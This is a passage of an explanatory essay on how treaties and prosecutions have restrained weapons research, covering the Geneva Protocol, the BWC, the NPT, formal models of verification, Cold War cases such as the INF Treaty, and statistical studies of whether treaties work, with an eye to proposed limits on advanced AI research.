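# When treaties and prosecutions restrain dangerous research

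## What treaties and trials can forbid, and how their effect is judged

For more than a century, states have tried to stop each other from making or using certain weapons, and occasionally from doing the research that leads to them. They have mostly used treaties, but they have also imposed bans on defeated enemies and put scientists, doctors and suppliers on trial. They first targeted poison gas and germs, then nuclear explosives. People who want to halt work on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or on some kinds of biology, now cite this record as a precedent, while their critics see it as a warning.

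Whether it supports either side depends on what the bans forbade and whether they changed what anyone did, and both are easier to misjudge than they seem.

### From research to use

A weapon passes through roughly five stages: research, development, production in quantity, possession and use. Research establishes whether a weapon is possible and how it works. Development turns that knowledge into a working design, or in biology into an agent that survives storage and release, and usually involves testing. The boundaries between stages are unclear, especially between research and development, but a treaty's drafters have to choose which verbs to use, and the ban begins at the earliest stage those verbs cover.

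A ban only on using a weapon is easier to police, because an attack in war is hard to hide, but it lets each side keep a stockpile it has merely promised not to use. Banning earlier work on the weapon gives more warning, but that work tends to look like ordinary science or industry. Materials, techniques and findings that have both peaceful and military or harmful applications are usually called dual use.

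The Geneva Protocol of 1925 applies at a late stage, when weapons are used. In the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), from the database of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the parties renounce the use in war of poisonous gases and of "bacteriological methods of warfare", but only "as between themselves". The protocol does not stop a party from inventing, making or storing the same gases.

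The delegates met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade, and an American senator, Theodore Burton, proposed that they forbid the export of war gases, according to The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), an essay on the website of the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders. A technical committee consulted chemists, physiologists and bacteriologists, who replied that peacetime industry used all the necessary materials every day. One of them thought that a chemical works could switch to war production "almost overnight". Other delegates objected that an export ban would leave the producing countries armed and everyone else without these weapons. The conference therefore banned only the use of the gases, the stage at which nobody can mistake a poison gas for an industrial chemical. Although the ban did not constrain acquisition or stockpiling, Zanders (2025) argues in *The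 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it made these weapons illegitimate, and that the complete bans of later decades rest on that.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, applies at a much earlier stage, beginning with development. Under Article I each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" any biological agent or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers any weapon, equipment or delivery system designed to use such agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

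Research is not among the five verbs in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The text does not support some secondary accounts that describe the treaty as a ban on weapons research. *Biological Weapons Convention*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists the same five verbs in its summary of the article. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat (1997), states that the treaty contains no provisions restricting biological research.

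Goldblat tentatively suggests that the drafters left research out of the ban because civilian research is difficult to tell apart from military research, and defensive military research resembles offensive. A state that wants better masks, filters and detectors, all of which the BWC allows, has reason to study how an agent spreads through the air, and so does a state that wants to attack. The same difficulty weakens the ban that the drafters did write. Goldblat observes that a country can develop warfare agents inside a research facility and then produce them quickly, and that the parties have never agreed how much of an agent is too much for peaceful purposes. The omission of research does not make every project lawful, since a project aimed at a weapon becomes development at some point, but Article I does not define that point.

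Lawful work therefore differs from unlawful work mainly in its purpose. *The INTENT Framework*, a paper by Bijl, Cürük and Ding on how to apply the BWC's definition, counts this as a strength, because a definition based on purpose also covers techniques that did not exist in 1972. But it calls the difficulty of proving intent the treaty's critical weakness.

Article I does not mention use either. The BWC leaves use to the Geneva Protocol, which some states had joined with reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind. Most parties infer that the BWC also bans use, because a state would first have to possess the weapons, which the treaty forbids. Their 1996 review conference addressed the point in its final declaration, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

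Nuclear treaties draw the line elsewhere, and the best known, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, draws it differently for different states. States without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The recognised nuclear powers make no such promise and may continue to develop and produce them, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons*. Under Article I in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, they must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state build them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since January 2021, makes no exception for the nuclear powers. Its list of banned activities, as given in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Treaty on the Prohibition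 of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), begins with "develop, test, produce, manufacture" and again omits research.

The Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, explicitly bans research. Article 3, in the Centre for International Law's *1996 African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty* (1996), commits each party "not to conduct research on, develop, manufacture, stockpile or otherwise acquire" any nuclear explosive device, and not to seek or give help with such research. The treaty entered into force in July 2009, according to the United Nations' *Treaty of Pelindaba*. Drafters can therefore write such a clause when they want one, though they probably found it easier here because the forbidden object is so specific. Hardly anyone needs a nuclear explosive device for civilian work, and Article 8 does not restrict peaceful nuclear science.

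The treaty's checks are narrower than the promise in the clause, though. The treaty requires inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose stated purpose is to verify that no party diverts nuclear material to explosives, but a physicist can work out a bomb design on paper without diverting any material.

The table compares these texts and adds the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. "Yes" means the treaty's main prohibitions name the stage.

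| Treaty | Research | Development | Production | Possession or acquisition | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | No | No | No | No | Yes, between parties |
| NPT, 1968 (states without nuclear weapons) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| BWC, 1972 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but implied |
| CWC, 1993 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty of Pelindaba, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
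| TPNW, 2017 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### States and persons

All of these treaties bind states. If a party breaks the BWC, the others can consult or complain to the UN Security Council, but nobody goes to prison under the BWC itself. Trials rest on individual criminal responsibility, the rule that a court can punish a person for an international crime even when that person acted for a state. The rule took hold with the Nuremberg trials after 1945.

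National law connects treaties and prosecutions. Article IV of the BWC obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its own territory, which in practice calls for a criminal statute. Goldblat complained in 1997 that not all parties had taken the necessary steps. International criminal law is narrower. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use poison or poisonous gas, and a 2017 amendment adds biological weapons for the states that accept it, but neither makes research or development a crime by itself.

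Courts, then, tend to act after someone has done harm, so a trial can restrain later researchers only indirectly. It may deter them by leading them to expect that they would be caught and punished. Or it may add to the stigma on a practice, a shared judgement that the practice is illegitimate however useful it is. Treaties can create stigma too, and Zanders credits the Geneva Protocol with doing so.

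### Compliance and effectiveness

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. When it is weak, they can be unable to settle who has complied. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the BWC and convened a formal meeting of the parties, who reached no consensus on whether the allegations had merit (Arms Control Law, *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, 2022).

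Even if everyone's conduct were known, that would not settle whether a ban had worked. Compliance means that conduct matches the promise. Effectiveness is the difference that a treaty or trial made to behaviour, compared with what would have happened without it. A country with no reactor, no enrichment plant and no interest in a bomb complies fully with the Treaty of Pelindaba, but would behave the same way if the treaty did not exist. A ban can also restrain a government that breaks it, such as one that runs a secret programme at half the size it wanted because it fears discovery.

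The example of the uninterested country illustrates a wider difficulty called the selection problem. States choose which treaties to join, and they most readily join those that require the least change from them. Suppose ninety states have no wish for some weapon and ten want it badly. If the ninety sign a ban while the ten stay out and build the weapon, the treaty has had no effect. Yet comparing the two groups would make it look highly successful, because every member complies and every state outside has the weapon. The TPNW resembles this case, since no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

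Selection also affects which weapons are banned, because governments may agree to ban the ones they have already decided they can do without. According to Goldblat's account of the BWC, the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and decided to destroy its stockpile whether or not an international agreement followed. It was also the only state to announce that it had destroyed a stockpile. Britain declared that it had no stocks, and the Soviet Union falsely declared the same. None of the three clearly gave up a weapon because the BWC required it. The treaty may still have kept the United States from reversing its decision, or kept other countries from starting programs, but the number of members in good standing is very weak evidence of its effect.

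Prosecutors can try only the people they can take into custody, who are often from the losing side of a war. These people may differ a good deal from those whom a threat of punishment would have to deter.

The record can also make bans look less effective than they were, because a ban that works may leave little evidence. When a defence ministry drops a proposal because its lawyers object, the only trace is a memorandum in a closed archive, and a young virologist who picks a different topic leaves no trace at all. Failed bans produce defectors, investigations and memoirs, so a collection of well-documented cases will include too many failures. Undiscovered programmes have the opposite effect, making compliance look better than it was. There is no particular reason to think that these errors cancel out.

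### Conditions that might make the difference

Several conditions could plausibly explain why some bans and prosecutions restrained people and others did not, though the evidence may not support all of them.

- The states concerned see little value in the weapon. The American decision of 1969 suggests how much this could matter.
- Other parties can detect violations. Biology is the hard case here: Goldblat warned that a few people could make large quantities of toxic substances quickly, in facilities that outsiders would struggle to identify.
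- Inspections are tolerable to those who undergo them. The access that proves compliance can also expose secrets, and Bijl and colleagues expect audits of biological facilities to raise fears of espionage and of commercial loss.
- Penalties are credible. A complaint under the BWC goes to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself or a friend.
- Few actors have the capability, or there is a choke point, a scarce input through which others can exercise control. Enriched uranium is the standard example. The experts of 1925 found nothing like it in chemistry.
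- The weapon or practice carries a stigma.
- In the case of trials, someone has custody of the accused, and some state is willing to prosecute.

These conditions often occur together. For example, a weapon that generals think useless is easier to condemn, and its owners have fewer secrets to protect from inspectors. If a ban holds when every condition is met, we cannot tell which of them mattered. We learn more from cases in which one condition was missing, such as a ban without inspections, or a suspect whom no government wanted to try despite strong evidence.

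Each kind of evidence can establish different things. Formal theory, which models rival states as players weighing costs and risks, can identify conditions that would be enough for a ban to hold if governments reasoned that way, but not whether they do. Comparisons across many treaties and weapons can reveal patterns and partly correct for selection, but they rely on few cases and on judgments about what counts as a success. Archives provide the best evidence of motive, because they can show what officials thought a weapon was worth and whether the treaty came up when they decided. They are available only for governments that have opened their files or lost control of them. Trial records contain detailed testimony about what individuals knew and did, but the effect on everyone else has to be judged from the aftermath, including the pardons and resumed careers. Restrictions on research itself,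 including moratoriums (temporary halts, whether voluntary or imposed), offer the most direct test of stopping work at its earliest stage. Most have been short, and many applied only to researchers who depended on one government's money.

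## Theory of when rivals can agree to a ban and keep it

States arm to get better terms from their rivals. If two rivals could foresee the terms an arms race would produce, they could agree to those terms straight away and save the cost of the weapons. The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, yet states rarely make such agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model to explain why.

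Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals refuse the inspections that would make a ban work because the access that proves compliance can also expose military secrets. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. The more familiar explanation for why bans fail is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can remove the suspicion by letting its rival inspect. Inspectors who could go anywhere without notice would find a violation immediately, so neither side would need to trust the other.

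### A deal without inspections

The model has two states, A and B, in dispute over something they can divide. B might arm, and A might respond, for example with an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat these responses alike, since each is costly to A and protects its position relative to B.

In each period, A either takes its costly action, which ends the game, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer (a refusal also leads to conflict). If B accepts, it then decides in secret whether to invest in the weapon. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A may detect the attempt, and B must invest again for another chance.

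Without a deal, B invests, and A either puts up with it or fights. Both lose by this. In a deal, A makes B better offers in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches B cheating. Coe and Vaynman first consider a "closed" deal, in which A relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Such a deal can hold if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ (delta) is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1.
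- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period's investment produces the weapon.
- τ (tau) is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, the value the two sides together save by keeping the deal.
- k is what one period's investment costs B.
- W is what B can expect from then on once it has the weapon, and V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before that. W − V is therefore the gain from successful cheating.

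The right-hand side is what B expects to gain from one secret attempt, minus the cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is what B expects to lose by making it. S is the most that A can pay B for restraint, because A would be better off without the deal if it paid more. B loses that payment if the attempt succeeds, because success reveals it, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

The following example applies the condition to invented numbers. Let the thing in dispute be worth 1 per period and let δ be 0.9, so that the whole future is worth 10. Let λ be 0.1, k be 0.1 and S be 1. If the gain from successful cheating is 5, the right-hand side is 0.35 and the left-hand side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so A must have at least a 32% chance per period of detecting an attempt. If the gain is 7, A needs about 54%. These rates can be enough even for a secret weapon because B will usually need several attempts.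 At a detection rate of 32%, if B kept trying, it would get the weapon before A noticed only about one time in four.

A weapon needs closer monitoring if B can build it quickly or if it would shift the balance of power a great deal. τ is lower when outsiders can't easily tell the weapon from civilian technology. Coe and Vaynman point out that a complete ban on nuclear weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, since a few hidden warheads matter much more when the other side has none.

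### A deal with inspections

If A cannot see enough on its own, B can let inspectors in. This raises τ, but A may also learn where B's bases are weak or how many other weapons it has, and so improve its own prospects in a conflict. An "open" deal therefore has to meet two conditions. The first is the inequality above, with the higher τ and with S and V recalculated to allow for A's stronger position. The second is

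1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here X is what A could expect from starting a conflict while B was open to A's inspectors, and V is again what B can expect without a deal. The left-hand side adds up what the two states could get by openly abandoning the deal, A by attacking and B by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The initial 1 is the value of the current period, which they have already divided. The right-hand side is everything there is to share. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can satisfy both states.

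To continue the invented example, suppose that without inspections A could expect 7 from a conflict and B could expect 2, or 7 once it had the weapon. The second condition then holds only while X is at most about 7.6, so inspections may improve A's prospects by 0.6 and no more. Suppose also that A's own intelligence gives a detection rate of 10%, and that whatever A gains in military prospects B loses. If every further ten percentage points of detection give A an extra 0.1, any level of access that yields between 35% and 71% will support a deal. If every ten points give A an extra 0.3, A needs at least 43%, while B cannot safely allow more than 30%. No level of access satisfies both. (The minimum is above 32% in each case because a stronger A will pay B less for its restraint.)

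The severity of the trade-off depends on what is banned and what else inspectors would see while checking for it. If the banned item is small, quick to make or easy to disguise, inspectors have to see more places more often. Inspections reveal fewer secrets in a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants than in one whose army runs the factories.

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. The first requires access to a few large plants that work slowly. The second could require access to many military bases, because a state can pass off the tests involved as work on conventional explosives. If the last steps towards a bomb are that hard to inspect, research is probably harder, because there may be nothing to find except people and documents.

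### Battleships and armies between the wars

The great powers spent much of the period between the world wars negotiating over arms. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships, but the powers reached no such agreement on armies or air forces.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each government could see on its own. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could follow the work. The British Admiralty told the cabinet in 1932 that nobody needed inspections to count ships or determine the size of their guns. A navy might slightly exceed its tonnage limit unnoticed, but the Admiralty expected to detect any large excess. In the model's terms, λ was low and τ was high, and the naval treaties contained no inspections.

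Land and air forces were the opposite case. Conscription let France expand its forces quickly, and British officials thought they had to count every German man of military age as a potential soldier. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because they could not separate the military industry from the civilian one. Inspections might have solved this, since British and French officials believed Allied supervision of defeated Germany had worked. But Britain refused to accept similar inspections at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this tolerable only as long as other countries did not know.

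This episode does not fit the model perfectly. A is supposed to exploit what it learns by attacking or arming. British ministers instead worried that France, which they had promised to defend under the Locarno Treaty, would discover how little the promise was worth. American planners' fear was closer to the model. They worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

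In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman also consider whether governments limited offensive weapons and spared defensive ones. They found little support for this in the records of the conferences, where each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade. Then politics changed in Germany and Japan, and both openly abandoned the limits, so poor monitoring did not cause the failure. The model is better at explaining why the powers could make this deal than why they stopped wanting it.

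### The superpowers

American officials understood this trade-off by 1951, when the CIA estimated what each superpower would learn from a mutual census of armed forces. It concluded that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but also expose the United States more. It expected Moscow to "gain heavily" from inspections of atomic research, but thought Washington would gain more from the general information inspectors would pick up in a closed society. A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal acknowledged the same trade-off.

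Coe and Vaynman compare pairs of negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed an inspected freeze on both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want inspectors in their own plants either. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, a similar agreement without inspections. Reconnaissance satellites had improved by then, and each side could use them to count the other's silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. The test ban of the early 1960s followed the same pattern. It covered explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, because the parties could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests.

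The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the main example of an open deal. It eliminated a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which could be moved at night, out of sight of satellites. The Reagan administration at first demanded the right to inspect any site at any time. As a treaty neared, its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

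One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike and had the same first stage. Their second stages differed, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors could learn from it whether a missile was banned, but very little else. Soviet officials watched the device so closely that they later complained that some images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

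These cases leave little doubt that officials on both sides worried about the trade-off, but they are weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome. The Soviet Union had another reason to reject the freeze, which would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. Governments were also not always sincere about inspections. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse.

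In the INF case, a scanner lowered the risk of inspections, but the Soviet leadership also changed its mind about how large that risk had been. Mikhail Gorbachev's political colleagues came to suspect that the generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorganisation and waste. If so, the severity of the trade-off depended partly on who in Moscow was assessing it. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how important the cases are, but not how much of that spending a milder trade-off would have prevented.

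### Better monitoring can be better spying

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) argues that when monitoring is the obstacle, whether better technology solves the problem depends on how the technology works and who has to consent to it.

Satellites help because they can observe a country whether or not it signs a treaty, so they make more activities visible without adding to the dangers of signing one. Commercial satellites also let a government that suspects a violation publish a picture without revealing what its secret satellites can do. But a state that knows what a satellite can detect also knows what it can hide. In 1979, American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained details of their satellites that would help it evade the limits in SALT II.

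Tools that work only with the other side's permission raise a different problem, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The monitoring state has to limit what a device collects and convince the monitored state that the limit is real. Human inspectors do badly on this measure because nobody can stop them from looking around or remembering what they see. A fixed camera does better. The INF scanner did well because American experts explained to their Soviet counterparts how it worked.

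That solution is harder with advanced equipment, because explaining the device may reveal the owner's best technology. Vaynman suggests that negotiators may therefore prefer old and familiar tools. She expects drones to help a state that watches from outside a rival's borders, but to discourage agreements that would allow drones inside, because a drone can easily leave its agreed route.

Her assessment of AI is similar. Software that sorts through satellite images makes unilateral monitoring more effective, but in a cooperative arrangement it makes the monitored state more nervous, because an algorithm may combine seemingly harmless details with other data to reveal something sensitive. Some of her technical evidence has aged since 2021, such as the ease with which stickers could fool an image classifier, but her argument about combining data becomes stronger as the software improves. Her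 main remedy is for rivals to develop the monitoring tools together from the start, so that each knows what the tools can do.

Coe and Vaynman consider another solution, a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. This works only if both sides believe that the inspectorate is impartial and that no intelligence service has infiltrated it. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectorate in Iraq after 1991.

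### Doubt about the other side

In the 2019 model, each state knows exactly what the other wants, and the only secret is whether B is arming. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) drops the assumption that states know each other's aims. She argues that adversaries are more likely to reach an agreement when political upheaval in one country, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes the other less sure of what to expect. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, so they are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states, even under a broad definition that includes both the Treaty of Versailles and the Biological Weapons Convention.

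Growing uncertainty about how a rival will behave can lead states to agree to a ban in two ways, and neither requires them to conclude that the rival has changed for the better. States that expected each other to behave well may have relied on an informal understanding. Once they begin to doubt it, they hedge by writing it down and adding some light reporting. States that expected each other to cheat had no reason to negotiate. If they come to think that the rival might now keep its word, a deal with intrusive monitoring is worth the risk.

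The INF Treaty is her leading example of the second route. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and they asked him how much verification to demand. On the Soviet side, memos from late 1986 discussed Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. Vaynman partly infers what Soviet leaders concluded from this, and she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce. Gorbachev made Soviet policy harder to predict, but he also wanted arms control more than his predecessors had. That could also explain the treaty, and one case cannot show which mattered more. The book also analyzes the agreements statistically, which is a better test of the claim.

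### What the model leaves out

Coe and Vaynman leave domestic politics out of their theory, and they defend this omission more directly than any other. Other scholars have blamed hawkish legislators and officials for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks object because they expect the other side to cheat, and that enough monitoring would satisfy them if the trade-off did not rule it out. This reply seems to overlook that an opponent may have reasons no inspector can address, such as not wanting to hand a president a success. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) treats the leader's own reputation as a factor and examines whether hawkish leaders are better placed than dovish ones to get a treaty ratified.

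Stigma does not appear in the model either. The model assumes that B will arm unless A gives it a reason not to. Coe and Vaynman set aside the case in which B would not arm anyway as uninteresting, but it is one of the most interesting cases for judging bans. In the invented example, B forgoes the weapon without a deal if the gain from having it is below about 1.1. A government that comes to see a weapon as disgraceful or useless might cross that threshold and need no inspectors. The model can represent this change as a smaller gain or a higher cost, but it cannot explain what caused it. The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 might be such a case, and if so, the theory would explain little about it.

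The model also treats each state as a single actor that knows and controls everything on its territory. But a private company could do the forbidden work without its government's knowledge, and inspections could expose an innocent company's trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian plants to carry relatively little risk, which is true for military secrets but not necessarily for commercial ones.

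The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out the harm done by broadening a ban to make it easier to verify. The powers of the 1920s, for example, could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have done enormous harm to civilian life. A ban on dual-use research could raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since governments can sometimes make a narrow ban verifiable by forbidding harmless work as well.

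Finally, some weapons may be so decisive that no later punishment would deter a state from building them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that even then a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military value. With perfect monitoring, A would know as soon as B started building the weapon, and would be no worse off than without a deal.

This depends on their initial assumption that B can make only modest progress before A can react. In the invented example, if the chance of success in one period rises from 10% to 50%, the gain stays at 5 and A detects every attempt, the temptation is 2.15 and the expected loss only 0.9, so the deal fails. With the other numbers unchanged, certain detection is no longer enough once the chance of success passes about 22% per period. Without a deal, A would have attacked before B's first attempt, but by signing, A agrees to wait, and B may succeed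 on that first attempt.

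## Studies that compare many treaties and weapons

Several researchers have compared large numbers of treaties or weapons to find out how often governments have met the conditions under which a model predicts a ban would hold. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest of these comparisons, the first systematic review of research on the effects of treaties, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to do what their drafters intended.

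### Treaties of every kind

The team looked for every quantitative study of a treaty among more than two countries. They found 224 and combined the results of the 82 they rated higher in quality. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty).

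Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did unusually well even on social outcomes, with studies linking joining it to less child labour and easier migration. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour.

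A convention on children's rights is unlikely to have caused more children to work. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. If so, the bad result partly reflects which governments signed, and the underlying studies have not removed this selection bias.

The team also tested four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

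This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's model, even though monitoring is central to it. In the model, monitoring restrains a state only because the other side withdraws its concessions when it detects cheating, so a committee that reads reports but cannot act on them would also have no effect. Trade agreements may do better because they also allow retaliation: a country harmed by a broken promise can raise its own tariffs in return.

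The review is weaker evidence about weapons than its headline suggests. It covers only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes SALT I and the INF Treaty, two of the most important arms control agreements of the Cold War. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the review's published protocol, lists environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of the fields to compare, but not security. Studies of weapons bans are therefore probably a small part of the evidence. The review also leaves out archival histories because they contain no statistical estimate.

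The z-statistic also depends on the amount of data, as well as the size of the effect. With four times as many independent observations, the same effect produces a z-statistic about twice as large. Economists have yearly trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, whereas only a few dozen countries have ever seriously considered building nuclear weapons. A security treaty could therefore change behaviour as much as a trade agreement and still have a lower z-statistic. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which is more cautious than their title.

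Selection could also bias the enforcement result. If governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, adding penalties to another treaty would achieve less than the comparison implies. But if they reserve penalties for the promises they are most tempted to break, the comparison would understate the effect of penalties. We can't tell from the review which is more common.

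Two other findings could matter for weapons. Treaties negotiated by more countries seemed to achieve less, perhaps because a large conference has to weaken the text until everyone accepts it. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal. That would fit Zanders's view that the Geneva Protocol worked by making gas illegitimate. But governments also sign treaties just after changing their minds, as the United States did with biological weapons, in which case signing did not cause the change.

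Political scientists were arguing about this long before the review. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments tended to follow it. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that these countries had already differed from the others before they accepted the rule, so the treaty mostly screened governments and did little to constrain them. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not show that it fails to constrain. They also argued that von Stein's statistical method rested on strong assumptions and that selection explained little of the gap between the two sets of results. Specialists therefore disagreed about selection even in finance, the field where treaties have the best record.

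### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its members

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has had more statistical attention than most weapons treaties. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted thirteen quantitative studies of whether membership went with less nuclear proliferation. Six found that it did, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to deal with selection directly, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*

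*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how selection makes the NPT's effect hard to measure. Some governments that joined never wanted a bomb, but others may have wanted one and joined because allies pressed them or because they wanted civilian nuclear technology, only to find that inspections made a weapons program harder. A government might also want a bomb after its predecessors joined the treaty, but hesitate to withdraw because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. All of these governments have reason to claim that they never wanted the weapon, so the data do not show which ones the treaty held back.

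Fuhrmann and Lupu analyzed country-years, each covering one country in one year. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty from its measurable characteristics. They then paired country-years inside the treaty with country-years outside it that had a similar estimated chance of ratifying and were alike in other respects, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The idea is that if two countries were equally likely to join and only one did, a difference in their later conduct is better evidence of the treaty's effect.

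In the matched sample, the estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for a non-member and 1.14% for a member. If each figure is the chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year and stays constant for a decade, a non-member would have about an even chance of starting one in that time, and a member roughly a one in nine chance.

Matching can only balance what researchers have measured, and they can't measure a secret wish for a bomb. Suppose the treaty had no effect, and that countries that secretly wanted the bomb had an 8% chance of pursuing it each year, compared with 0.5% for otherwise similar countries. The study would still produce both of its estimates if about 82% of the matched non-members and about 9% of the members secretly wanted the bomb. These invented numbers illustrate how closely membership would have to track secret intentions, even after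 matching, for selection to explain the whole gap. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests likewise indicated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

However, a large hidden factor is possible. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea to give up a secret weapons programme, and South Korea ratified the NPT in the same period. In a statistical model, South Korea's restraint could look like an effect of the treaty when it really came from fear of losing American protection. Separating the treaty's effect from that of American pressure could also be a mistake, since the treaty gave the United States a standard demand to make and inspectors to check compliance.

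CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that any statistical method can fully identify the treaty's effect, because countries did not join at random. The data are also poor, because governments hide when their nuclear programmes begin and end, and there are so few programmes that reclassifying a handful can change a result.

Comparing members with non-members can also understate a treaty's influence, because a treaty may restrain non-members too. If the NPT encouraged suppliers to restrict exports to everyone, or reassured a non-member about its neighbours, that restraint would not show up in the difference between the two groups.

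Defenders of the treaty often point to its record. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn. This is impressive, but we would also expect it if the most determined governments stayed out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison is much better evidence than the unadjusted record. It makes it more likely than not that the NPT has an effect, though the size of that effect remains very uncertain.

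### Telling military from civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states can ban some technologies and not others. It starts from the observation that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. This can't by itself prevent arms control, because every modern agreement has limited something with at least some civilian value. But technologies differ in how their civilian and military uses are related.

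They classify 24 weapons technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy, and it determines how much else the inspectors would see. Integration therefore offers a way to estimate in advance how severe the transparency–security trade-off will be.

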